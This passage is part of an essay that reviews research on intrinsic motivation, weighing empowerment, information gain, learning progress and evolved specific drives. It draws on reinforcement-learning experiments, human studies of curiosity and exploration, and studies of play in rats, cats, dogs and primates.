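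A thirsty agent in that world was never far from its next meal, so the delay was short. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, describes an experiment with a much longer delay. Two corners of the grid held boxes, and an agent could eat only by opening a closed box that had food in it and eating at the next step. In one version, an agent lived for 20,000 steps, but the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000. With the agent's discount factor of 0.99, food 10,000 steps away counts for about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ times as much as food now, so no agent could have opened boxes at the start of its life for the sake of that food.

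The researchers then searched 54,000 reward functions for the one that led agents to eat the most over their lifetimes. It rewarded eating, but it also rewarded opening boxes. Hunger normally scored −0.05, but hunger next to a box that had just come open scored only −0.01. Agents with this reward function opened boxes throughout the first half of their lives, so when the food appeared, they already knew where the boxes were and how to reach them. They then ran back and forth between the two boxes and ate from both. Agents with the best reward function based on eating alone mostly stayed near one box and waited for it to close. Some other reward functions produced even more box-opening, but those agents didn't take the time to eat.

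This is clear evidence that a specific drive can bridge a delay that the agent itself can't. It doesn't show that a specific drive works better than a general one, because every reward function in the search depended only on hunger and the state of the boxes, and none rewarded control or information. An agent that sought empowerment might also have gone to the boxes, since opening one makes a visible difference. But it would have valued being able to open them, which isn't a reason to open them thousands of times.

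The experiment also shows what evolution can build into an agent. Every world had boxes that would eventually hold food, so a liking for opening boxes was useful in all of them. The boxes' corners varied between worlds, so each agent had to learn where they were. Singh and colleagues expect the same in animals, with built-in rewards reflecting what stays constant across environments and learned values reflecting what is particular to each. If later generations lived in worlds where boxes never held food, the liking for opening them would only waste time.

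*Intrinsic motivations and open-ended learning*, a 2019 review, describes an earlier model by Schembri and colleagues with a similar separation between childhood and adulthood. Simulated robots spent a childhood learning skills from evolved internal rewards. Selection then depended on how well those skills helped with later tasks. The robots needed no information about these tasks during childhood, because earlier generations had in effect already tried them.

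Evidence from real animals suggests that at least some of these rewards are built in. Singh and colleagues cite experiments in which hungry rats explored unfamiliar places before eating, and rats crossed electrified grids to reach new places. If exploring were attractive only because it had led to food, the attraction should fade once food stopped following it, but it doesn't. Children also start exploring very soon after birth, before they could have learned that it leads to food or comfort. This evidence counts against the theory that animals learn to explore because it leads to other rewards, but it fits a general drive for information and a collection of specific drives equally well.

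### What evolution can't store

Evolution accumulates information slowly. If half the young in a generation die, the survival or death of each one carries at most one bit of information, and that bit reflects everything it did. This difficulty led Klyubin and colleagues to propose a universal measure. In the world of boxes, for example, testing 54,000 reward functions for 200 lifetimes of 20,000 steps each takes 216 billion steps to find that opening boxes is useful. Natural populations can carry out such searches for problems that every generation meets, but not for a problem that first appeared last year.

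A stored drive can also outlast its usefulness. Salge and colleagues point out that a behaviour evolution selected for its benefits may become harmful when circumstances change. A general drive would adapt better, because an animal can work out within its own lifetime what gives it control in new surroundings. It could still fail, though, because new surroundings may also offer trivial kinds of control, such as switching between a hundred channels with a remote.

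Whether a general or a specific drive could teach a skill therefore depends on how soon the skill gives the learner more control and whether the skill has been useful for many generations.

| Behaviour | More control soon? | Useful for many generations? | What could teach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A baby moving its hand | Yes | Yes | A general or a specific drive |
| A newborn bat flapping | Very little | Yes | A specific drive |
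| A child using a new gadget | Yes | No | A general drive |
| An adult saving for a pension | No | No | Reasoning or other people |

Byrnes and Cannell argue most about behaviours like the first, which either kind of drive could produce alone and to which both may contribute. Byrnes accepts that a baby with an unfamiliar grasping device on its hand would eventually learn to use it through general mechanisms such as curiosity, but he doubts that these mechanisms explain all of a baby's early grasping. Separating the two kinds of drive requires looking at behaviours like the second and third.

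Evolution could also have stored something between a liking for boxes and a full calculation of control. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) describes a method for adjusting an agent's internal reward function so that the agent earns as much reward as possible over a lifetime of many episodes. This internal reward can depend on the agent's whole history, so it can be high the first time the agent tries something and low afterwards. Such a rule can favour exploration that loses reward in early episodes but makes up for it later. An animal with a rule like this would be curious about many things without ever estimating how useful its knowledge would be.

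The genes might also control when each drive is strong. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an evolutionary search sets the relative strength of three extra rewards, each based on a stage in how animals' motivation develops. One of them, modelled on the strong response to rewards in adolescence, draws the agent toward its goal at every step. Cannell similarly suggests that genes set the balance between curiosity and control at different ages. A young animal could then be curious while its parents protect it and become more interested in control as it grows up, without foreseeing that it will one day be on its own.

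## Curiosity and exploration in people

It should be easier to find out what drives exploration in people than in kittens, because experimenters can give people an unfamiliar game without telling them what to aim for and record every choice. But researchers disagree about what counts as curiosity. Many use the word for a desire to know something even if the knowledge has no use, as *The magic, memory, and curiosity fMRI dataset of people viewing magic tricks* does. On this definition, someone who looks up the time of a train they have to catch is seeking information but isn't necessarily curious.

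Curiosity in this sense includes wanting information that has no apparent use. People want to know the answer to a trivia question, often most when they half know it already. They accept a risk of electric shock to find out how a magic trick works. They climb a hill for the view, then do what they would have done anyway. If nothing a person learns will change a choice, the value of the information is zero, and it adds little or nothing to their control. If Cannell is right that control and useful knowledge drive most learning, these cases must be by-products of a drive that is usually useful. That drive should be easier to see where people have real options to discover.

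### A game of combining elements

In the online game *Little Alchemy 2*, a player starts with water, fire, earth and air, and combines two elements at a time. Fire and earth make lava, and lava and sea make primordial soup. There are 720 elements, but only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations make anything. The game offers no outside reward, yet some people play for hours. *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks et al., 2023) analysed 4.7 million attempts by 29,493 players, who on average made 158 attempts and found 51 elements.

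Brändle and colleagues defined an element's empowerment as the number of other elements it could help make. Combining life with clay makes a human, which leads to 83 other elements. This is more empowering than combining life with space to make an alien, which leads only to a UFO. The measure captures how an element opens up options, but it isn't channel capacity. It describes one element rather than the player's whole situation, and it includes combinations with elements the player may not have yet.

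Players don't know the recipes, so the researchers had to estimate what a player would expect. They trained two neural networks on word meanings and part of the recipe list, one to predict whether a combination would work and the other to predict what it would make. They then compared each combination a player chose with a random one the player could have chosen. Players preferred combinations with high estimated empowerment and elements they had seldom used, which the researchers treated as a sign that uncertainty attracted them. The link with choice was stronger for empowerment (coefficient 0.38) than for uncertainty (0.22). However, the method couldn't fully distinguish a preference for uncertainty from random choice.

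Players were also more likely to use a new element immediately if it led to many others. They tended to keep playing after making empowering elements, but success alone made them more likely to stop, perhaps because they liked to finish with a success.

A combination that makes nothing can't be empowering, so a player who only wanted to make something new would also tend to choose combinations with high estimated empowerment. This complicates the main result. When Brändle and colleagues compared successful choices only with other successful combinations, and failures only with failures, the coefficient for empowerment was 0.08. It was 0.12 in another analysis that accounted for the predicted chance of success. These analyses calculated empowerment in slightly different ways, so the figures aren't strictly comparable with the original coefficient of 0.38, but they suggest that much of that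 effect came from players expecting a combination to work.

The most informative result came from comparing two smaller versions of the game, each with 345 elements to discover. The second version had the same recipes as the first but scrambled pictures and meaningless names. In the ordinary version, 97 people found an average of 89 elements, and their choices depended more on empowerment (coefficient 0.30) than on uncertainty (0.09). In the scrambled version, 98 people found an average of only 28 elements. The coefficient for uncertainty was again 0.09, but the one for empowerment was slightly negative.

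Both versions offered the same options, so people evidently pursue options only when they have reason to expect them. This is Byrnes's point about what an animal can know. Players of the scrambled game were in something like a newborn's position, and they explored by trying what they hadn't tried much before. That fits Cannell's view that agents seek surprise before control, although the researchers didn't model how players' expectations changed as they learned.

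It is less clear whether players valued options for their own sake. Brändle and colleagues paid people ten cents for each new element in the two smaller versions. A player who cared only about money would therefore have sought empowering elements too, because they lead to many others. Nobody paid the players of the original game, but many presumably wanted to find as many elements as possible, and empowering elements would have helped with that. The game also never makes players choose between keeping options and using them, because elements don't run out. Brändle and colleagues add that players may have picked their own goals, such as making a solar cell.

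Players can explore this game without paying much attention to empowerment, so the game's design alone doesn't explain people's approach. In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025) gave the game to several language models. Most did worse than people and relied mainly on uncertainty, whereas people balanced uncertainty and empowerment. The exception was OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers.

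### Twenty minutes in Crafter

Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, used a measure closer to the formula for empowerment. They had 24 adults and 26 children aged eight to twelve play the survival game Crafter for up to 20 minutes. Players learned what the buttons did, but saw no score and were not told what to aim for. The researchers calculated three measures from each player's record: empowerment, the variety of situations the player had reached, and what they called information gain.

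The researchers calculated empowerment as channel capacity one step ahead, using the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. A situation consisted of what the player was facing, what they were carrying and any improvement in their condition, such as from eating, but movement didn't count. Players who had higher empowerment or had reached more varied situations tended to unlock more achievements, but information gain was not linked to achievements. Variety rose quickly at first and then levelled off, while empowerment rose steadily.

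The researchers calculated empowerment only from results that the player had already seen. If a player had never placed a crafting table, the record contained no evidence that placing one did anything. Anyone who got further in the game, for whatever reason, would therefore tend to score higher on this measure, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that the player explored well because they sought control.

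In the same experiment, the researchers rewarded one artificial agent for unlocking achievements and staying healthy, and another for reaching novel situations. Both ended up with more empowerment than the children, although neither received a reward for it.

Short records can also make chance look like control. Suppose a child presses each of two buttons once on a toy whose lamp comes on at random. Half the time, the lamp will come on after one button and not the other, and the control calculated from this record will be one bit. The average result is half a bit, although the child has no control. Lidayan and colleagues merged similar situations to get more observations of each. This should reduce the error, but it also makes the result depend on which situations they chose to merge.

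Their measure of information gain is further from its usual definition. It depends on how often a player has tried each action in each situation, regardless of the result. As the researchers point out, a player could score highly by trying many actions that did nothing. It is closer to a measure of novelty, so its weak link with achievements provides little evidence on whether people explore to improve their knowledge.

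The researchers also recorded what players said to themselves. Among the ten children who spoke often enough to analyse, those whose remarks more often expressed a goal, such as wanting some stone, unlocked more achievements (a correlation of 0.8). Adults showed no such link. The group of children was also very small, and a language model was used to classify which remarks expressed goals. Still, the result suggests that children may explore by setting themselves particular goals, without comparing how much control each situation offers.

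### Gopnik's link between control and causes

Alison Gopnik, a psychologist who studies how children learn and worked on the Crafter experiment, thinks that seeking empowerment and learning about causes are closely linked. Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025) set out the proposal in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*. They start from a standard account of causation, in which X causes Y if changing X from outside would change Y. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but moving the needle doesn't cause one. Empowerment likewise depends on how much an agent's freely chosen actions change what happens next. Someone who looks for actions that reliably change outcomes is therefore looking for causes.

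The proposal could explain how children learn about causes without comparing every possible theory. With only five variables, there are 29,281 possible diagrams of what directly causes what, even if we exclude loops. Innate knowledge could rule out many of them, but it wouldn't help much with things no ancestor ever encountered, such as a television remote. A child who sought control could start by trying actions and noticing which results followed, then combine these simple connections into a larger picture of how the world works. The proposal also gives a reason for the child to experiment, which the usual theories of causal learning mostly leave out.

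Some findings about young children fit this account. If two-year-olds see a hand push a toy car into a block and a light come on, they will push the car into the block to get the light. If they see the car move on its own, they look towards the light as if they expect it, but they don't try to produce it. By about age four, children can usually learn from events that nobody caused. They may therefore learn about causes first from what they and other people do, and only later from other events.

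Yiu and colleagues add that the babies who could move a mobile by kicking or turning their heads continued even when they had mostly stopped looking at it, apart from a brief glance to check that it had moved. In a more recent experiment, babies alternated between kicking and lying still, and watched what happened each time. A baby who only liked seeing the mobile move would have no reason to lie still. These findings strengthen the case that babies enjoy control, or enjoy finding out whether they have it, but they don't show that babies compare how many options they have.

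Yiu and colleagues go too far when they claim that learning an accurate causal model will "necessarily" increase an agent's empowerment. A child who learns that the moon causes the tides still can't move the moon. They answer that it is enough that someone could in principle move it. That is a good reply about what causation means, but empowerment concerns actions the agent can actually take. Learning can also reduce the control an agent thinks it has. Someone who discovers that the button at a pedestrian crossing isn't connected has a more accurate model of the crossing but no longer believes they can affect the signal.

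The claim is more plausible if children seek *gains* in empowerment, as the paper's title suggests. An agent that seeks gains has to keep finding new things it can control, whereas one that seeks empowerment itself can find a state where it has a lot of control and stay there. If one of two buttons on a toy lights a lamp, the first press brings a gain in both information and control, so a child's behaviour can't show which one the child wanted. The gains would differ for a music box that always played the same tune, because the child could learn the tune but not change it. Yiu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out the formal connection between empowerment and causal learning.

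### Three star machines

Yiu and colleagues tested the proposal by separating control from variety. They showed 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults three machines on a screen. Each had a large, a medium and a small slot, and a star put into any slot came out in some size:

- One machine always made the same size, whichever slot the star went into. Yiu and colleagues call it controllable.
- Another made large, medium or small stars to match the slot, which they call controllable and variable.
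- The last made all three sizes at random, which they call variable.

The researchers didn't calculate empowerment, but it is easy to calculate for the choice of slot. A person can use the matching machine to choose among three sizes, which gives log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The random machine gives zero bits because the slot doesn't affect the size. The machine that makes only one size also gives zero bits, because the result is always the same.

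Participants first had to make particular things. In one task, they had to make an extra-small star after each machine had gained an extra-small slot. The right choice was the new slot on the matching machine, which 46 per cent of children and 81 per cent of adults picked, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. Both groups also did better than chance when making hats of different sizes or bright and dim light bulbs. These results show that they understood the machines and could apply what they had learned to new objects, but they may have wanted control only because they needed it to make what the researchers asked for.

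The researchers then asked people which machine they would keep. When the machine was for work, to make new things, 49 per cent of children and 75 per cent of adults chose the matching machine, while only 20 per cent of children and 7 per cent of adults chose the random one. People chose the machine that always made the same size more often than the random machine, although neither gave any control over size, so they also seem to value knowing what they will get.

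When the machine was for play, 59 per cent of adults still chose the matching one, but children chose all three almost equally often. Both groups chose the random machine more often for play than for work. The behavioural empowerment hypothesis says that organisms act as if they were maximising empowerment when they have no specific goal. These results fit poorly with it, because people in this experiment preferred the empowering machine most when they had a goal.

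The result rests on one imaginary choice per person in each setting, so it isn't decisive. Everyone had seen how the matching machine worked before choosing, so it may have offered them little more to learn. A child who had seen nine results from the random machine might also have suspected a pattern. A drive for *gains* in control could then favour the random machine, at least until the child stopped looking for a pattern.

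In another experiment, 66 children and 60 adults used two machines. One controlled a star's size while its brightness varied at random, and the other did the reverse. Over 70 per cent of children and at least 80 per cent of adults chose the size machine for making things bigger and the brightness machine for making things brighter. Both machines had three slots and gave the same 1.58 bits of control, so the amount of control can't explain these choices. People chose according to which feature they needed to control.

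### Getting better at something

Other experiments suggest that people notice how fast they are improving. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021), 382 people guessed which of two foods various monsters liked. The monsters belonged to four families. One visible feature determined the answer in the easiest family, two families had harder rules, and the answers in the fourth were random, so nobody could learn them. After 15 compulsory rounds with each family, participants chose freely among the families for 250 rounds. The researchers told about half of the participants to learn as much as possible for a test, and let the others play as they liked.

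For each family, Ten and colleagues calculated how often a person had guessed right in the last 15 rounds, and how much that had changed between the earlier and later part of those rounds. They then fitted each person's choices with

attraction of a family = a × recent accuracy + b × recent improvement.

The improvement term measures learning progress. In each group, the model with both terms fitted the choices of more than 70 per cent of people better than a model with only one, even after a penalty for the extra term.

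This is good evidence that people notice their progress, but they didn't all seek it. The average weight on improvement was slightly above zero and varied widely between people, so many must have preferred families on which they were not improving. About 64 per cent of those who mainly sought improvement mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35 per cent of those who mainly sought families where they made many mistakes. People expecting a test spent 37 per cent of their time on the random family, where there was nothing to learn.

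Learning progress also seems to guide children. Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, had 102 four-year-olds guess where cartoon characters were hiding. Each character's hiding places followed a pattern with some noise, and the children could switch characters when they liked. They tended to choose characters that were new to them or that they were learning to predict. Results were similar in an experiment by the same group, *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, where participants also stayed longer where they were making more progress.

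However, "learning progress" has several formulas. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue that the measure should count declines in performance as well as improvements. Suppose a character changes its hiding places and a child's guesses suddenly get worse. The usual formula gives a negative score, so a child guided by it would leave just when there is something new to learn. With absolute values, the score is positive. Chartouny and colleagues say new experiments are needed to tell the versions apart.

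Ten and colleagues didn't test empowerment, but their task shows how easily it can be confused with other signals. A person who knows a family's rule can choose whether to be right or wrong, which gives them one bit of control over the feedback, while someone who can only guess has none. The accuracy term could therefore partly measure a liking for control. On average, people who were free to play as they liked preferred families on which they were more accurate, but they may simply have enjoyed being right or wanted an easy way to get through 250 rounds.

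### Half-known answers

Trivia questions are a simpler test of curiosity, because the answers usually have no practical use. In *The Wick in the Candle of Learning* (2009), by Kang, Hsu and colleagues, people read 40 questions, such as what instrument was invented to sound like a human singing. They guessed each answer, then rated how curious they were and how confident they were in their guess. Curiosity was highest at moderate confidence and lower at either extreme. In a second experiment, people were more willing to spend tokens or wait for an answer when they were more curious about it, which suggests that the ratings reflected a real desire to know.

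The usual explanation of curiosity is the psychologist George Loewenstein's information-gap theory, in which people become curious when they notice a gap in their knowledge. Loewenstein compares curiosity to an appetite that a little knowledge stimulates and a full answer satisfies. Someone who knows nothing about a subject isn't curious about it because they haven't noticed a gap.

If curiosity depended only on information gain, it should rise as confidence falls. When a person is torn between two instruments, the answer removes one bit of uncertainty. When they have no idea which of sixteen instruments it is, they are much less confident, and the answer removes four bits. But in the upside-down U, curiosity falls when confidence is low. Learning progress might explain the fall if people expect to learn little about a subject they know nothing about. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity*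 describes evidence that people are more curious when they think they are likely to learn something.

The pattern also depends on the questions. In *On the interplay of curiosity, confidence, and importance in knowing information*, Spitzer, Janz and colleagues (2023) gave 43 people the original trivia questions and found the upside-down U again. With questions about COVID-19, a curve based on confidence predicted curiosity hardly better than a model that ignored confidence. For both sets, people's ratings of how important it was to know the answer predicted curiosity better than the confidence curve did.

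Spitzer and colleagues also describe an experiment by Dubey and Griffiths that varied how useful the answers were. Participants could wait ten seconds to see an answer, and later took a paid test on ten of the 40 questions. When every question was equally likely to come up, people were most willing to wait for the answers they knew least about. When questions they felt confident about were more likely to come up, they were most willing to wait for answers they half knew. Value of information predicts this pattern, because an answer is most useful when a person doesn't know it and will probably need it. But the participants had money to gain, so their choices don't show that curiosity about useless facts follows the same rule. It could, if people are usually more likely to need facts about subjects they already know something about.

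Other experiments don't show the upside-down U. *The limits of curiosity* cites research in which people became steadily more curious as they became more confident that their guess was right, perhaps because they wanted to confirm it. In *Reliable retrieval is intrinsically rewarding*, which tested memory for pairs of words, confidence didn't reliably predict curiosity. A theory of curiosity therefore shouldn't depend heavily on the upside-down U.

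### News that changes nothing

People will risk an electric shock, as well as a short wait, for useless knowledge. In *Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger*, Lau, Ozono and colleagues (2020) showed 32 people videos of magic tricks and pictures of food. After each one, a wheel of fortune showed the chance of winning a gamble. Participants who accepted the gamble and won might later learn the trick's secret or get the food. If they lost, they could expect a shock at the end of the experiment. They had already felt a sample shock and wore the electrodes throughout.

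People accepted the gamble less often when a shock was more likely, so they wanted to avoid shocks. But they accepted more often when they were more curious about a trick, and this link was about as strong as the one between wanting a food and gambling for it. In a follow-up experiment with 29 people, curiosity had no detectable effect on how likely they thought they were to lose, so people seem to have known the risk and taken it anyway. When Lau and colleagues scanned the brains of 61 people, decisions to gamble for knowledge and for food both came with greater activity in the striatum, a region that responds to many kinds of reward.

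A secret might be useful socially, but Lau and colleagues also cite experiments in which people gave up part of a future payment to learn immediately the result of a lottery they could no longer affect. Suppose a lottery pays either 10 or nothing next week, with equal probability. Someone who gives up 0.5 to learn the result today has an expected payoff of 4.5 instead of 5. In return, they get one bit of information a week early. That bit has no value under Howard's definition, because they have no choice left to make about the lottery. It also gives them no control over the result, so neither of Cannell's two quantities directly explains why they give up the money.

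One reply is that the habit of wanting to know is usually useful. Buyalskaya and Camerer, in *The neuroeconomics of epistemic curiosity*, describe curiosity as a drive for information without a practical use, which researchers presume to be adaptive because it helps people build their picture of the world. Outside a laboratory, early news of money would often be useful, since a person might, for example, put off a purchase. People who had to establish that each piece of news was useful before wanting it would often miss their chance, so it may be better to want news in general.

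This explanation is plausible, but value of information would then explain only why evolution or experience gave people a liking for news. The liking itself would be closer to a desire for information gain. The explanation also needs limits, because almost any useless behaviour could be attributed to a habit that is useful elsewhere. If people learned the habit from experience, their willingness to pay should fall after many rounds in which the news did them no good, though it might not if the liking is innate.

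Another reply is that people enjoy looking forward to a reward. Someone who learns today that they have won can enjoy the thought all week, so the news affects how they feel even if it doesn't affect what they do. But this explains a preference for early news only if knowing is better, on average, than hoping. Suppose someone has an even chance of winning, and a week of knowing they have won is worth 2, while a week of knowing they have lost is worth nothing. A week of knowing is then worth 1 on average. If a week of hoping is worth 0.5, early news adds 0.5. If hoping is worth 1, the news adds nothing, and if it is worth 1.5, people should prefer to wait.

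Anticipation can also explain why people sometimes avoid news. Spitzer and colleagues mention that many people already in medical care turn down free HIV tests each year, although the result could be very useful to them. A general drive for knowledge can't easily explain this unless fear can outweigh the drive. Anticipation explains it easily, but if the value of news depends on whether it is likely to be good, people no longer have a single drive for knowledge.

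The pleasure of anticipation can't explain curiosity about the past, though. Dolan (2026), in *Neuroscientists identify brain regions that drive curiosity for what might have been*, reports evidence that people seek to learn what they would have got from an option they turned down, even when the answer causes regret. For example, someone might check the price of a house they decided not to buy. A habit of learning from missed opportunities explains this better than anticipation does, since knowing the price might improve a later decision about another house.

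It is still unclear why people climb the hill to see the view. They may want information, enjoy the sense of looking over a large area, or have the kind of innate liking for landscapes that Byrnes suggests. Experiments with gambles and trivia questions can't settle which, because they offer people the answer to a question, and someone admiring a view may not have a question in mind.

### Telling the signals apart

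The studies that compare empowerment with other signals don't all measure the same thing. Suppose a child has a pencil but no paper. Brändle and colleagues' measure would count everything the pencil could draw with paper. One-step channel capacity would show no control over drawings until the child had paper. If the child had paper but had never used a pencil, Lidayan and colleagues' calculation would still give zero, because the record would contain no drawings. A child could seek one of these quantities and ignore the others, so positive results for all of them aren't repeated evidence for a single drive.

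Even with a single definition, empowerment often rises and falls with the other signals. Mantiuk and colleagues combined information gain with empowerment in their simulated agents partly because an agent needs a good world model to calculate empowerment, and information gain improves the model. Learning how things work therefore usually shows a person more ways to control them, and gaining control usually requires learning how they work. A correlation between a player's choices and empowerment doesn't show whether the player wanted knowledge or control.

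An experiment could separate these drives by letting children choose between a keyboard they had already mastered, a music box with a long tune they could learn but not change, and a lamp that flickered at random. Children driven by empowerment should choose the keyboard, those driven by learning progress the music box, and those driven by prediction error the lamp. Children driven by *gains* in empowerment would have no reason to choose any of the three, so the experiment would need a fourth toy with controls they had yet to work out. The experiment with the star machines came close to this design, but participants had watched each machine nine times before they chose one to keep, so they had little left to learn about the two predictable machines.

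## Play in young animals

Young animals invent games without toys or instructions from an experimenter, so their play should show what they seek when nobody has given them a task. Cannell thinks they mostly seek control and information, while Byrnes thinks they are born wanting to play.

### What counts as play

For decades, as *The drivers and functions of rock juggling in otters* recounts, researchers recognised play mainly by whether an animal seemed to be having fun. The biologist Gordon Burghardt replaced this with five criteria, which *Playing it cool*, a study of young macaques, sets out. Behaviour counts as play if

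1. it has little immediate function;
2. the animal does it voluntarily and finds it rewarding;
3. it differs from the serious version, for example by being incomplete or exaggerated;
4. the animal repeats it, but not in a rigid way;
5. the animal is relaxed and free of stress.

A kitten chasing a leaf meets all five criteria for play. It can't eat the leaf, nothing forces it to chase, it pounces without a killing bite, no two chases are quite alike, and it will probably stop if a strange dog comes into the garden. A caged tiger that paces the same path all day fails the fourth criterion and probably the fifth.

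Robert Fagen's older definition required play to develop, practise or maintain an animal's abilities or relationships, which makes play useful by definition. Burghardt's criteria leave open whether play is useful and whether its reward comes from control, from information or from something specific to play.

Play differs from exploration, although one often leads to the other. A kitten that meets a paper bag for the first time will probably approach slowly and sniff it. As Di Domenico and Ryan (2017) explain in *The Emerging Neuroscience of Intrinsic Motivation*, anything new may be dangerous or rewarding, so animals often investigate it cautiously. Once the kitten knows the bag is harmless, it may spend ten minutes diving in and out. By then it has little left to learn about the bag, so a drive for information explains the sniffing better than the diving. A drive for control better explains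 the diving, because the kitten can make the bag crackle, slide and collapse whenever it likes.

### The cat and the dog

Cannell's main example of play comes from his own home, where a young dog and a young cat developed several games. In the main one, the dog chases the cat and tries to tackle it, while the cat runs or jumps to safety. If the dog catches the cat, it holds the cat down and teases it, and the people in the house often step in. At first the cat chased and attacked about as often as the dog did, but over time it learned that it nearly always lost the wrestling. The cat also plays an ambush game, attacking the dog only from a safe place or within reach of one.

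Seeking control explains these tactics well, since the cat has few options when it is pinned and more when it is near a table it can jump onto. The dog gains some control over the cat. Cannell accepts that part of the skill is instinctive, since both animals already liked chasing balls and small objects. But he thinks one general drive is a simpler explanation than a separate innate aversion to every situation that leaves an animal with few options. It is simpler than that, but just one dislike, of being held down, combined with ordinary learning, would also lead the cat to jump onto the table.

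Byrnes asks why the cat and dog start the game. Once a chase is under way, the cat has an obvious reason to avoid being pinned. But if both animals are resting and have nothing to compete for, they could ignore each other.

Suppose the cat can bring about eight distinguishable outcomes when free, which gives it 3 bits of control, and two when pinned, which gives it 1 bit. It keeps all 3 bits if it rests on the table. If it starts a chase and spends a quarter of the game pinned under the dog, it averages 2.5 bits, so a cat that sought only control would stay on the table. But the cat can also make the dog run, turn and stop. If counting these reactions doubles the number of outcomes while the cat is free, the average rises to 3.25 bits, and the cat should start the chase. The general account can therefore predict either choice, depending on what the cat counts as an outcome.

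The cat could also be playing to gain information, since it can't yet predict everything the dog will do and each chase may teach it something. This explains the first few games better than the hundredth, unless the cat is still improving. Byrnes himself argues that animals have an innate drive to play-fight. He points out that they do it even if they have never seen a real fight, and that any benefit to them as adult fighters would come far too late to teach them to start.

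### Play without practice or a cortex

Most experiments on play use rats, which mainly play by wrestling. In *The Function of Play in the Development of the Social Brain*, Pellis, Pellis and Bell (2010) describe how each rat tries to reach the nape of the other's neck, which it nuzzles gently if it gets there. The defender can dodge, stay on its feet and turn to face the attacker, or roll onto its back and fend the attacker off. When one rat lies on its back with the other on top, researchers call it a pin.

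In *The effects of early social isolation on the motivation for social play*, Ikemoto and Panksepp concluded that rats' basic motivation to wrestle depends little on earlier learning. They kept some rats alone from the age of 15 days and others with their littermates. At 24 days they moved every rat to its own cage, then watched pairs with the same upbringing. The rats isolated from 15 days played at least as much as the others. If rats had to discover that wrestling gives them control, those with no chance to discover it should have played less.

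A general drive for information might still contribute, because another rat is very interesting to an animal that has spent nine days alone. That would explain why the rats approached and sniffed each other, but not why they wrestled in the way rats normally do.

In a more drastic experiment, Panksepp, Normansell and colleagues removed the cortex, which Cannell thinks does most of the learning in people, from newborn rats and watched them play as juveniles (*Effects of neonatal decortication on the social play of juvenile rats*, 1994). These rats invited others to play as much as intact rats did, and played about as vigorously. When two of them played together, they pinned each other about half as often as intact pairs did, and for less time. But when one played with an intact rat, the two pinned each other equally often.

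Rats without a cortex play as much as intact rats, even though they pin each other only half as often. In *The role of the cortex in play fighting by rats*, Pellis, Pellis and Whishaw (1992) found that these rats attacked as often as intact rats and were just as likely to defend themselves. But they used adult defences instead of juvenile ones, and adult defences less often end with one rat on its back. Their play also became more and then less frequent with age, as it does in intact rats.

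A rat therefore doesn't need a cortex to want to play or to perform the moves. This is strong evidence against the most elaborate version of the computed reading, in which an animal plays because its brain has searched a detailed world model and found that play offers many options. A rat without a cortex could still make a cruder estimate of control, since other parts of the brain also learn. The result fits the evolved-drives reading, because older parts of the brain could contain an innate liking for wrestling.

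Cannell could reply that people depend on the cortex far more than rats do, so rats are a poor guide to children. Some evidence suggests that pleasure, at least, doesn't depend on the cortex in people either. *Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience* describes children born without a cerebral cortex who smile and laugh at appropriate moments. But enjoying something is different from starting a game, so these cases don't show how much of ordinary children's play is learned.

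### Play bows and play faces

A dog that wants to play often lowers its chest and keeps its rump in the air. Byrnes cites this play bow, along with human laughter, as evidence that evolution has equipped each species specifically for play. Such signals help because many play moves look like attacks. In *Adult–adult play in captive lowland gorillas*, the gorillas mostly made their play faces just before or just after an aggressive-looking move, when a partner would most need to know it was playful.

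A drive for control could explain why a dog uses the bow. If bowing reliably starts a game, it gives the dog some control over what another dog does next. But the drive doesn't explain why dogs in general use the same signal. If every dog had to find its own way of starting a game, one litter might bow while another spun in circles.

Cannell's account can accommodate the play bow if dogs are born with a tendency to bow and the general drive leads them to use it, much as he suggests for a bat's flapping. The bow would then be an innate action, not an innate reward. Still, an innate play signal would be of little use to a species whose young didn't reliably want to play. So play signals fit a specific drive to play better, although they don't rule out a general one.

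Animals may have to learn part of this communication. Popular Science's *Why some cats love dogs* reports that play between species is risky because a misread signal can lead to a real fight. Even so, cats and dogs that grow up together often become playmates. Heather Brooks, a specialist in animal behaviour, told the magazine that living close together probably makes animals more confident in reading each other's signals. Cannell's cat could have learned when the dog was about to chase it, even if the dog was born knowing how to bow.

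### Giving up control

Cannell accepts that restraint in play-fighting needs a more specific explanation than empowerment. The cat doesn't fully extend its claws, and neither animal bites with full force. He suggests this restraint is an animal equivalent of empathy or altruism. But players also give up control in ways that have little to do with protecting their partner from injury. At a wildlife park in Germany, a young ring-tailed lemur jumped on a larger adult of another species, who rolled onto her back and let the youngster tackle her.

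Juvenile rats routinely give up control during play. They mostly defend themselves by rolling onto their backs, although staying on their feet works better and makes it easier to counterattack. The rat on top also gives up an advantage. An adult usually keeps its hind feet on the ground and holds its partner down with its front paws. A juvenile often climbs onto its partner with all four feet, which makes it unsteady and gives the partner a much better chance of counterattacking.

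An animal that maximised its control over the next few seconds would do neither of these things. Both are therefore direct evidence against the simplest as-if reading, that animals with nothing more urgent to do behave as if they were keeping as many immediate options open as possible.

One possible defence of the general account is that an animal that always wins may lose its playmate, so giving up some control in one bout could preserve the option of another. *Groups of familiar male rats form unstable partner preferences when play fighting* describes turn-taking as a feature that distinguishes play-fighting from real fights, which fits this explanation. Cannell's cat may also fit, since it wrestled eagerly at first but turned to running and ambushes after losing nearly every match. But a young rat would first have to learn that partners leave if they always lose.

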